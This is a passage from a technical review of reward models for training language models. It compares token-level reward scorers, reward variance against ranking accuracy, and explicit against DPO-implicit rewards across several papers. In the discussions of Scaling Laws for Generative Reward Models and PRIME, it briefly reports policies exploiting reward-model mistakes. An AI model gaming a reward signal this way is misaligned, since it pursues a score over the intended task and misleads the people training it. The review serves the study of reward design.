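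Such ratios depend heavily on how well the slower method does, because a better method passes it almost immediately if its accuracy levels off early. The process model's policy peaked at 28.20% on MATH, only 0.6 points above the supervised baseline in the main results, while the Q-RM policy reached 31.60%. The process model was also trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels for a different model's solutions, so the comparison changes the training data as well as the reward. On GSM8K, the discount factor may have slowed the outcome model.

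In the main experiments, the scorer was more than 20 times as large as the policy. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two experiments using REINFORCE with a scorer and policy of equal size, both built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for GSM8K and from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for MATH. Q-RM gave higher accuracy than the outcome model and DPO-RM in both experiments, so its advantage over them doesn't require a scorer much larger than the policy. Each experiment covered only one model and one benchmark, and neither included PGG-RM. In another test on GSM8K, the three reward models also ranked in the same order for policies with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

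### Worse at ranking, better for training

Researchers usually judge reward models by how often they give the preferred answer in a pair the higher score. By that measure Q-RM was the worst of the three. On RewardBench, a public collection of such pairs, the averages over four categories were 81.1% for the outcome model, 79.1% for DPO-RM and 75.7% for Q-RM. Q-RM scored only 56.1% on difficult chat questions, where guessing would give 50%. It also came last on 787 held-out pairs from GSM8K, although the policy trained with it was the best on that benchmark.

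Chen and colleagues explain that an outcome model judges whole answers well but does not evaluate individual actions, which matter more in reinforcement learning. The ranking test also uses only the average of Q-RM's token scores, and scorers that fit the same preferences equally well can train different policies, as in the two-token example.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but the policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes only competent letters of condolence. A reward model could rank every pair of letters correctly while scoring all the competent ones between 0.90 and 0.91 and incoherent ones below 0.5. The policy would still learn very slowly, because everything it writes gets almost the same reward.

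The relevant quantity is the variance of the rewards for answers that the policy itself writes to one prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times higher. The paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. The comparisons between reward models also assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

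They then tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true rewards while keeping their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.63 for the trained model with the most variance. It improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated with variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's own answers at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy correlated with the gain more strongly than either alone, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to demonstrate the effect.

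Accuracy becomes more important as training continues, because the policy eventually exploits the reward model's mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which compares judges that write a verdict before or instead of giving a number, shows how much the stopping point can matter. With a specially trained judge that reasons before its verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached at that step with an untrained version of the judge. In a separate test of successive versions of one judge, the most accurate version did not train the best policy.

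Chen and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues in support of Q-RM but do not measure the reward variance of any of their models. Standardising each batch equalises the overall spread, but the theory concerns the spread among answers to the same prompt. An outcome model that mostly separates easy questions from hard ones would keep a large spread over the batch while barely separating better answers from worse ones to the same question. That could explain why the outcome model did better with RLOO, which compares answers to the same prompt, but this explanation would not show that token scores were responsible for Q-RM's success.

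It is also unclear which reward model was most accurate on the policy's own answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was not among the nine models that wrote the training pairs, and the answers in RewardBench also came from other models. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained without any of the policy's own answers was the most accurate of the five on outside data (76.2%) but the least accurate on the policy's answers (58.7%).

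### Reading token credit from an ordinary reward model

Two methods from 2026 use the gradient of an existing reward model to estimate how much each token contributed to the reward. They don't use the log-ratio or train a special token scorer.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, ask how much the reward $R$ would change if a meaningless padding token replaced token $i$. Testing every token separately would require one pass of the network per token. They approximate the change by

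$$I_i\approx\nabla_{e_i}R\cdot(e_i-e_\varnothing),$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that represents the token in the reward model and $e_\varnothing$ is the vector for padding. One forward and one backward pass give this value for every token. Their method, P2T, starts from a process model's reward $R_s$ for a reasoning step and gives token $i$ the reward

$$R_s\Big(1+\eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j|I_j|}\Big),\qquad \eta=0.5.$$

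Because P2T uses absolute values, a token in a good step gets a bonus if its influence was large, even if it lowered the reward. P2T therefore measures a token's importance, whereas Q-RM tries to measure whether the token was a good choice. A version of P2T that kept the signs scored lower on seven mathematics benchmarks, at 52.6% compared with 53.8%.

Those figures are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached 48.0% with GRPO and outcome rewards alone. Adding the process model's step rewards raised this to 50.6%, and dividing them among tokens added the remaining 3.2 points. That last gain is surprisingly large, because in a step of 50 tokens the formula increases the average token's reward by only 1%. The benefit must therefore come from a few tokens with much larger shares.

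Wu and colleagues also compared P2T with two log-ratio rewards, training all three from the same starting model. PRIME, which keeps retraining its reward model during reinforcement learning, averaged 36.0% on mathematics and programming tasks. SPRO, which uses the policy's own log-ratio, averaged 38.4%, and P2T averaged 40.7%. But only P2T used a process model trained to judge individual steps. In the Qwen experiment, the choice of process model changed results by up to 3.8 points, more than the gain from dividing rewards among tokens.

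Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* that a token's importance to the reward doesn't alone determine the effect of making it more probable, because that effect also depends on which tokens lose probability. Their method, DATC, uses the reward model's gradient to estimate the value of every possible token at a position, then calculates whether the planned update would raise or lower the reward.

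The sampler in the earlier example gives "12", "3" and "5" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose their estimated values are 1, 0 and 0. DATC predicts how the reward would change after a small step that makes the drawn token more probable. The predicted change is +0.12 for "12", −0.27 for "3" and −0.16 for "5". The two wrong tokens are equally bad, but the number for "3" is more negative because the same change to the logits would shift more probability. DATC uses these numbers to divide GRPO's advantage among the tokens, keeping the advantage's sign and its average over the answer.

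On AlpacaEval, DATC raised the win rate of Qwen3-14B-Base from 37.4% with plain GRPO to 49.6%. It added at most 9.1% to computing time in the four settings Hu and colleagues tried. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, the win rate rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. Shuffling DATC's weights among the tokens of each answer lowered the base model's win rate to 32.6%, below plain GRPO, so it mattered which tokens received which weights.

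In the same comparison P2T won 36.4%, about the same as GRPO. It had made large gains in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, but they trained on mathematics with a process model, while Hu and colleagues trained on general instructions with a model that rates whole answers. A token-credit method can evidently work well with one kind of reward model and add little with another.

Neither paper tests Q-RM, although Hu and colleagues cite it. A limited search found no independent replication of Q-RM's results. The models in the original experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and Chen and colleagues capped the mathematics runs at 1,024 tokens, a small fraction of what current models write for hard competition problems.

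## Why a separate scorer often ranks answers better: two explanations

In the RewardBench comparison by Chen and colleagues, the outcome model ranked answers slightly better than DPO-RM, although both started from the same language model and learned from the same pairs. Other researchers have found the same order, often with a wider gap. The two kinds of scorer can also share the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves only the formula for the reward to tell them apart. The implicit reward is the log-ratio from DPO, while the explicit one is

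$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle.$$

Here $h_{x,y}$ is the network's hidden vector after it has processed the prompt and the whole answer, $u$ is a trained vector of the same length, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product.

The gap also appears in recent models. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO scored 55.4 on average. Four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models' training data differed, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the formula.

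Two papers from 2025 try to explain the gap with controlled experiments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a function that checks answers is easier to learn than a policy that writes them. Razin, Lin and colleagues dispute that this explains ranking accuracy, and argue in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards depend too much on the particular words in an answer.

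### Why the two routes should agree

Developers can train a policy directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, or in two stages, first training an explicit reward model on the pairs and then training the policy on the reward model's scores. The two-stage method seems wasteful because processing the pairs can lose information but cannot add any, and the answers that the policy samples during training carry no new human judgements.

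Swamy and colleagues make this objection precise with a scorer, here called a token-sum scorer, that rates an answer by adding up a policy's log-probabilities for its tokens. This is an implicit reward without the reference model. Their Theorem 2.2 shows that the two routes produce the same policy if the explicit reward models and the token-sum scorers cover exactly the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum at every stage. This holds however many pairs there are and whichever answers they cover.

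Both routes minimise the same preference loss over the same set of functions, so the best explicit model $\hat r$ and the best token sum $\log\hat\pi$ are the same function. In reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp\hat r(x,y)$. Since $\hat r$ equals $\log\hat\pi$, that policy is $\hat\pi$, the same one that direct training produces. Theorem 2.3 extends the result to DPO with a reference model, if the network can represent the best policies.

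In the two-token example, a token-sum scorer trained on unlimited preference labels would learn in one stage the same four log-probabilities that reinforcement learning produces from the rewards.

If the two-stage route does better in practice, one of the assumptions must be false. The assumption about matching sets of functions is only roughly true of real networks. Even when two scorers share every layer except the last, the difference in that layer can change which functions a network of a given size can represent.

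### Two stages did better on summaries

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, using about 93,000 preference pairs. They used DPO in both versions, with the same settings and number of training steps, so that a difference between training algorithms could not explain the result. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the explicit reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO.

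With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage policies had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher. The explicit model even improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same human labels. The improved policy also did better on the training objective, which doesn't involve GPT-4o, so the gain did not come only from how GPT-4o judges answers.

The researchers then tested several possible reasons for the gap.

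| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training takes more steps | A second pass of ordinary DPO over the pairs | The two-stage policy was still better |
| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly three times as many prompts in the second stage | Almost no further gain |
| Explicit models benefit more from varied data | Pairs written by a single model, with labels from GPT-4o | The second stage still improved the DPO policy |
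| DPO controls drift from the reference model less well | The same form of control in both routes | The gap remained |

They do not claim to have ruled out these factors completely. The last test is the least conclusive because two runs with the same penalty can still drift in different ways.

They also compared three scorers as judges of summaries. The explicit model predicted held-out preferences best, followed by the token-sum scorer and then the DPO scorer. When each scorer picked the best of several summaries, the same order emerged as the number of candidates grew.

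Differences in training settings complicate this comparison. The explicit model had ten times the learning rate of the DPO scorer and half its batch size. The comparison also measured fit by the preference loss, which depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order. A DPO scorer with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 and a low learning rate may give probabilities close to 50% even when it ranks the two answers correctly. Picking the best summary depends only on the order, so that test avoids the problem of scale but not the difference in learning rates.

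### Checking as the easier thing to learn

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation that starts from a familiar idea in computer science. For many problems, checking a proposed solution seems to take much less work than finding one, a difference they call a generation–verification gap. For example, a sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check.

In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to recognise a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to choose the right turn at every junction, so it needs training examples that show which turn is right at each one.

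This contrast alone does not explain the gap, because Theorem 2.2 shows that both scorers can represent the same set of functions, and by classical learning theory both should then need the same amount of data. The explanation also assumes that neural networks tend to learn simple functions when several fit the data, and need fewer examples to learn them. If a good reward function is simple, an explicit model can learn it from the available pairs. The second stage then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct training searches all policies.

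According to Swamy and colleagues, a token-sum scorer can't find the simple reward because it has to learn a Q-function, which is often more complex than the reward. This is the double burden on a language model's logits that Blondel and colleagues described. Even when scores and policies correspond one to one, one can be much harder to learn than the other.

Theorem 3.1 states the proposed benefit formally. If the second stage loses nothing, two-stage training gives the same result as fitting the pairs directly using only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The theorem assumes rather than proves that simple rewards are good enough. The researchers also don't know how to impose this restriction on DPO without first training a reward model.

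### Tasks on which the advantage disappeared

If this explanation is right, the two-stage route should lose its advantage on tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks from the same Reddit posts.

In one experiment, the summaries had to be two words long, with a limit of five tokens. This is close to the case of a single-token answer, where the best policy is a softmax of the rewards and there is no planning to learn. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. The second stage improved the DPO policy's win rate by about one point at most.

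The other task used a more complicated reward, ranking summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. A scorer would need the human summary for each post, and a policy with the same information could simply copy it. On this task, the second stage brought no improvement. A further pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

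Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible causes. Two-word summaries leave little room for one policy to be better than another. In the ROUGE-L task, the reward model has no access to the human summary when it scores a new summary. Its scores may have been inaccurate, and under nearly any theory we would expect training on inaccurate scores not to help.

There is also some direct evidence that good summaries are easy to recognise. Explicit reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as useful for picking its best summary as models of the same size, and much larger ones were no better. But the smallest had 1.4 billion parameters, so we can infer little from this about how simple the reward function is.

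If the explanation is right, the gap should also vanish with enough data, because the pairs would eventually determine the right policy in every state. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points on increasing fractions of the Reddit dataset. Swamy and colleagues infer that the dataset is too small to show the convergence. That may be true, but the prediction remains unconfirmed.

### Verifying without generating

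Razin and colleagues begin their reply with a version of this argument about ranking. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so raising the reward of correct answers raises their probability. If writing correct answers is harder than ranking answers, it would seem that the model must learn to write them before it can rank well.

Their Theorem 1 shows that it need not. They define a *verifier with margin $\delta$* as a reward model that scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Multiplying the reference model's probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives a model whose implicit reward is such a verifier. That reward is $\delta-\beta\log Z(x)$ for every correct answer and $-\beta\log Z(x)$ for every incorrect one, where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. The new model ranks perfectly, but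 it generates correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as often as the reference model. If the reference model succeeded once in a million attempts and $\delta=\beta$, the new one would succeed fewer than three times in a million.

That factor is small only when the margin is small compared with $\beta$. In the experiments $\beta$ was 0.01, so a margin of 1 gives a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. If a margin $\delta$ holds against every possible incorrect answer, the odds of writing a correct one must rise by a factor of at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$, whatever the construction. This is because each correct answer's probability, relative to the reference model, must exceed each incorrect answer's by at least that factor. An implicit model with a large margin can still generate poorly if the margin holds only against the kinds of incorrect answers it is tested on, or if the reference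 model's chance of success was vanishingly small.

Razin and colleagues then tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no one knows an efficient way to find a Hamiltonian cycle in every graph that has one. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 graphs of ten points each. Each graph came with one ordering of the points that formed a Hamiltonian cycle and one that did not.

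On 200 new graphs, the implicit models ranked the correct ordering higher 99.3% of the time and the explicit models 98.0%. But when the implicit models generated an answer for each of the 1,200 graphs, none were correct. The rejected answers were all orderings of the ten points, so training never required the models to rank a cycle above other kinds of text.

The absence of any correct cycle in the 3,600 answers from three training runs doesn't rule out a large improvement over chance. If a graph has only one cycle, 20 of the 3.6 million possible orderings are correct, so a random ordering is right about once in 180,000 attempts. Even a fiftyfold improvement would produce only about one success in 3,600 answers. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to rank cycles almost perfectly without becoming usable for generating them.

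The task also suits a scorer that adds up token scores. An ordering is a cycle if an edge joins each point to the next (and the last to the first), so most errors can be detected at the token where they occur. The quality of a summary may be harder to break down into scores for individual tokens.

### How one update spreads to other answers

The cause that Razin and colleagues propose comes from a calculation. Suppose training takes one small step on a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^w$ and rejected answer $y^l$. How does the reward of some other answer $\bar y$, to a prompt $\bar x$, change? They simplify the problem by keeping the hidden vectors fixed and training only the output layer. For the explicit model, the change is

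$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y^w}-h_{x,y^l}\big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong preference. The reward rises if the new answer's hidden vector is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected answer's. The words in the answer affect the reward only through this vector. Since hidden vectors tend to represent meaning, training on one answer can similarly change the reward of another that has the same meaning but entirely different words.

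The implicit reward changes by a sum over pairs of token positions, $k$ in the new answer and $j$ in a training answer:

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta g\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(y^w)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y^w_{<j}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(y^l)\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},h_{x,y^l_{<j}}\big\rangle\Big].$$

The inner products now compare the text before each token, and a coefficient multiplies each of them. For a training answer $v$, the coefficient is

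$$\rho_{k,j}(v)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_j]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<j})-\pi(v_j\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(a\mid x,v_{<j}).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is always positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones. It is most likely to be negative when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms. Training on a preferred answer can then lower the reward of a paraphrase.

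The effect is easy to calculate for one-token answers. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and "yes" is preferred to "no" in training. The hidden vector after each answer is a single number that represents how strongly the answer expresses agreement: 1 for "yes", 0.9 for "sure", −0.9 for "never" and −1 for "no". The vector before the answer has length 1, and the table leaves out the factors $\eta g$ and $\beta^2$.

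| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.50 | +0.65 | +2.0 |
| "sure" | 0.25 | −0.35 | +1.8 |
| "never" | 0.10 | −0.35 | −1.8 |
| "no" | 0.15 | −1.35 | −2.0 |

The explicit model learns to score "sure" above "never", although it has trained on neither. In the implicit model, the training step raises the logit of "yes" and lowers that of "no", but leaves the logits of "sure" and "never" unchanged. The softmax then lowers the log-probabilities of "sure" and "never" by the same amount, so their rewards also fall equally.

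Theorem 2 generalizes this result, assuming fixed hidden vectors, training answers of one token each, a small enough learning rate, and training data that both models can fit perfectly. On pairs of answers that never appeared in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, because the two rewards always tie and a tie counts as half right. This holds however well the hidden vectors represent meaning. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that is ranked correctly by the line separating the training answers' hidden vectors with the widest margin.

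These assumptions are severe, because in real training the hidden vectors change too, and long answers share many tokens with the training data. The theorem isolates one weakness, so its relevance depends on how much that weakness matters in ordinary networks. Razin and colleagues also cite a result by Shawn Im and Yixuan Li, who proved under similar conditions that an implicit model can generalise well to new *prompts* if the possible answers stay the same.

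### Reworded answers and new subjects

Razin and colleagues first looked for the weakness in a simple setting where training could change all the weights. They took statements from the Persona dataset and wrote four answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of scorer, built from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, learned to prefer agreement on 80 prompts.

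The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original answers perfectly, on new prompts as well as old ones. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

That is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that favored the wrong answers. They may have learned to penalize answers that begin with "My", which could account for much of the result. Half of the disagreeing answers in the training data began with that word and none of the agreeing ones did, but both of the reworded agreeing answers do, as in "My response would be certainly". The result supports the claim that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens, but another set of rewordings might have given a figure much closer to 50%.

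The main experiments used six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained both kinds of scorer on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and separately on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. They used GPT-4.1 to reword the UltraFeedback test answers and to translate them into French and Spanish. They also trained a third scorer, whose reward is the probability a language model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the models.

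| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
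| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 | 56.3 |

The explicit models were more accurate on reworded and translated answers. They were also more accurate on ordinary UltraFeedback test pairs, by more than ten points. Razin and colleagues explain this lead in the same way, since new answers to similar prompts also use different words. The explicit and implicit models had the same learning rate, and both reached over 99% accuracy on their training data, so this is better evidence of a difference in generalisation than the comparison by Swamy and colleagues, where the training settings differed.

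The order changed on new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models scored 83.0% on code and the explicit models 75.4%. On RewardBench mathematics, the implicit models scored 73.7%, while the explicit models were close to chance at 51.3%. Training on RewardMATH reversed the mathematics result, with the explicit models scoring 98.8% and the implicit models 51.5%.

The 98.8% is somewhat suspect because it is higher than the explicit models' accuracy on held-out pairs from their own dataset. This suggests that the two collections share an easily recognised feature, which could be mathematical correctness but could also be a difference in style between the preferred and rejected solutions.

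Razin and colleagues don't explain why implicit models do better on new subjects. Their theory gives a reason why explicit models might have no special advantage there, but not why they should do worse.

They also tested two other possible causes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first was that an implicit reward adds up contributions from every position in an answer, while an explicit model uses only the final hidden vector. To test this, they trained an explicit model on the average of all the hidden vectors. The second was the implicit model's use of a reference model, so they trained one without it. Neither change removed the pattern. Swamy and colleagues had found that dropping the reference model helped, but their token-sum scorer still ranked answers less well than the explicit one.

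The scorer that uses the probability of "Yes" helps narrow down the cause. Its reward is a token probability from an ordinary language model, like the implicit reward, but its results are mostly close to those of the explicit model. Both this scorer and the explicit model take the answer as part of their *input*. The implicit reward instead uses the probability of each answer token among the network's *outputs*.

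The same choice between layouts arose with token scorers. The transcript experiments by Liu and colleagues gave little reason to expect the layout alone to matter much, but Razin and colleagues offer a reason why it can, at least when wording changes between training and use. Their explanation also makes Q-RM's unspecified output layer more important. If Q-RM looks up its scores in a vocabulary-sized output, a training step with fixed hidden vectors would leave the scores of unseen tokens unchanged. Q-RM could then have the same weakness even without a normaliser.

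In every setting, the explicit models also gave the two answers to a prompt rewards that were further apart, relative to the overall spread of their rewards. After training on UltraFeedback, this relative gap on its test set was 1.01 for the explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit ones. According to the earlier work on reward variance, larger differences between answers to the same prompt should help a policy learn faster, but Razin and colleagues did not train any policies to check this.

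### How far the explanations conflict

The two papers partly address different questions. Swamy and colleagues want to explain why two-stage training produces better policies, and treat scorer accuracy as one piece of evidence. Razin and colleagues measure only scorer accuracy. They accept that the difficulty of generation may still explain why DPO's policies are worse, and suggest that reliance on particular words may be another cause.

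Theorem 1 proves that there is an implicit model that ranks well but generates badly. Swamy and colleagues are concerned with what training finds from a limited number of examples, so the theorem does not refute the idea that checking is easier to learn. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment is more relevant to their argument, because the implicit models learned to verify from only 1,000 graphs. But it covers a single artificial task in which errors are easy to trace to particular tokens.

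The two explanations differ on very short answers. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap to vanish when an answer is a single token, because the policy then needs no planning. Under Theorem 2, the explicit model can still rank unseen single-token answers better. In the experiment with two-word summaries, the advantage of two-stage training almost disappeared, which fits the view of Swamy and colleagues but does not settle the matter. The training set drew on about 93,000 posts, so most common words had probably appeared in it, and Theorem 2 is about words that had not. The experiment also measured the policies' win rates without reporting how accurately each scorer ranked two-word summaries.

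The ROUGE-L result fits both accounts. That reward counts matching words, so a scorer that depends on particular words would have little disadvantage.

The results on new subjects are hard to reconcile with the argument from simplicity. If explicit models do better because they learn a simpler function, one might expect them to transfer from chat to mathematics and code at least as well as implicit models, but the implicit models were ten points more accurate. A simple function can be the wrong one, such as a preference for a certain chat style, but then simplicity alone doesn't predict which scorer will generalise better.

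Neither paper establishes how large the gap is in current systems. Razin and colleagues used at most 2,000 training pairs, and a larger dataset would expose an implicit model to many more wordings of a good answer. In Chen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter models, the gap on RewardBench was only two points.

Neither paper reports training both kinds of scorer on several paraphrases of every answer, which would help distinguish the two explanations. The paraphrases should close much of the gap if implicit models rank badly because they rely on particular words, but most of the gap should remain if the cause is that a Q-function is harder to learn than a reward.

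## Rewards taken from models that generate text

DPO's log-ratio is one of several ways to get a reward from a model that generates text. In most of the tests by Razin and colleagues, the probability that an ordinary language model gave to the word "Yes" ranked answers about as well as an explicit reward model did. Developers can also use as a reward the probability of a reasoning step, a token that another model wrote, a known correct answer or a written verdict. In robotics, a model that generates actions can also serve as a Q-function.

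### Step rewards from outcome labels

A process reward model normally needs a label for every step. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, produces the labels automatically by sampling several continuations from each step and counting how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, that means 80 extra answers per problem. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, put the cost at 38.8 times the computation of training an outcome model. (This is not the team that developed TBRM.)

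Their own method needs only one label per answer, $l=1$ if it is correct and $l=0$ if it is wrong. The reward for the whole answer, $r_\theta(y)$, is the implicit reward from DPO, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy:

$$-\,l\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y)\big)-(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y))\big).$$

To score a partial answer, the software adds up the log-ratios of the tokens written so far. Call this running total $q_t$. The reward for a step is the amount by which $q_t$ changes over that step. The training labels never covered partial answers, so it isn't obvious that $q_t$ should mean anything. Proposition 3.1 gives the reason it does:

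$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\Big].$$

The proof uses only the fact that probabilities sum to one. The exponential on the right is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is the product of a ratio for the text so far and a ratio for the continuation. When we average over continuations drawn from the reference model, each continuation's reference probability cancels the denominator of its ratio. The continuation ratios therefore average to the sum of $\pi_\theta$'s probabilities over all continuations, which is one, so the whole average equals the ratio for the text so far.

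The running total is therefore an average of the rewards for all the ways the reference model might finish the answer, with extra weight on the high ones. Unlike the identity behind DPO, this holds for any pair of models and any loss. But the averaged rewards come from the model itself, so if they are wrong for continuations unlike those in the training data, the step rewards will be wrong too. This is one way to understand Gao and colleagues' objection to training on whole answers and scoring partial ones.

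The toy model for 3 × 4 + 5 illustrates the step rewards. Its answers are right 80% of the time after "12" and 20% of the time after "3". Suppose this is the reference model, and an implicit model has learned to score every correct answer exactly 1 above every wrong one.

| Token | True advantage | Implicit reward, $\beta=1$ | Implicit reward, $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" as the opening | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
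| "3" as the opening | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.06 |
| "17" after "12 + 5 =" | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| "16" after "12 + 5 =" | −0.80 | −0.86 | −0.99 |

With $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards are close to the true advantages. Yuan and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$, which makes $q_t$ close to the highest reward still attainable. Nearly all of the penalty therefore falls on the token that makes the answer wrong, and a poor opening is penalized very little.

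Their Proposition 3.2 proves that $q_t$ lies between the average and the maximum reward of the possible continuations. They consider this an advantage over Math-Shepherd, since the average underestimates a good step if the sampling model is weak, and the maximum overestimates a bad one. However, a value between two flawed estimates isn't always better than both, and the right value depends on which model will finish the answer.

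The formula also sets $q_t$ to zero at the prompt, so the implicit reward contains no information about how easy a problem is. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the rewards of its correct answers can average at most $\beta\log 2$. With $\beta=0.05$, this bound is 0.035, which the sigmoid maps to a 51% probability of being correct. The scores can still rank answers to the same problem, but they cannot be calibrated probabilities of success.

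Yuan and colleagues trained their implicit reward models on 33,000 mathematics instructions, each with eight solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then used each reward model to choose among many sampled solutions to MATH problems, giving each solution the score of its worst step. The solutions came from three language models that solved 9.6%, 44.6% and 63.2% of the problems in one attempt. The implicit models did better than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd and six published reward models. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data did not improve them further. The cross-entropy version was still useful when trained on one solution per problem, which would leave DPO with no pairs to train on.

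An implicit reward model is still a language model, so one network could both score solutions and write them. In these experiments, however, learning to score solutions generally did not make the model better at solving problems. Only the version trained with a loss called KTO improved as a policy, and it was the worst of all the versions at scoring.

### Updating the scorer during training

The policy's answers change during reinforcement learning, so a fixed scorer has to rate text that looks less and less like its training data. PRIME therefore keeps training its scorer, the implicit reward model, on the policy's latest answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and their outcome labels are enough to update the scorer. Each token's advantage combines the outcome reward with the implicit rewards from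 that token onwards, after subtracting the average for the other answers in the group.

The implicit rewards from token $t$ to the end of an answer add up to

$$r_\theta(y)-q_{t-1}.$$

Since $q_{t-1}$ depends only on the text before the token, it acts as a baseline. If later rewards count in full, the expected update is the same as if every token had received the whole-answer reward $r_\theta(y)$, though the step rewards can make training less noisy. Rewards from an ordinary process model do not cancel in this way. The survey warns that summing them also sums their errors, and that the policy can learn to exploit steps with mistakenly high rewards.

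According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. The paper's own method is for agents that act over many turns, and it compares two trajectories for the same task instead. It applies DPO's loss to whole turns and uses the most recent copy of the policy as the reference model.

### A teacher's probability for each token

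Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *on-policy distillation* the student writes the answers and the teacher only rates them. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines the reward for a token as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t).$$

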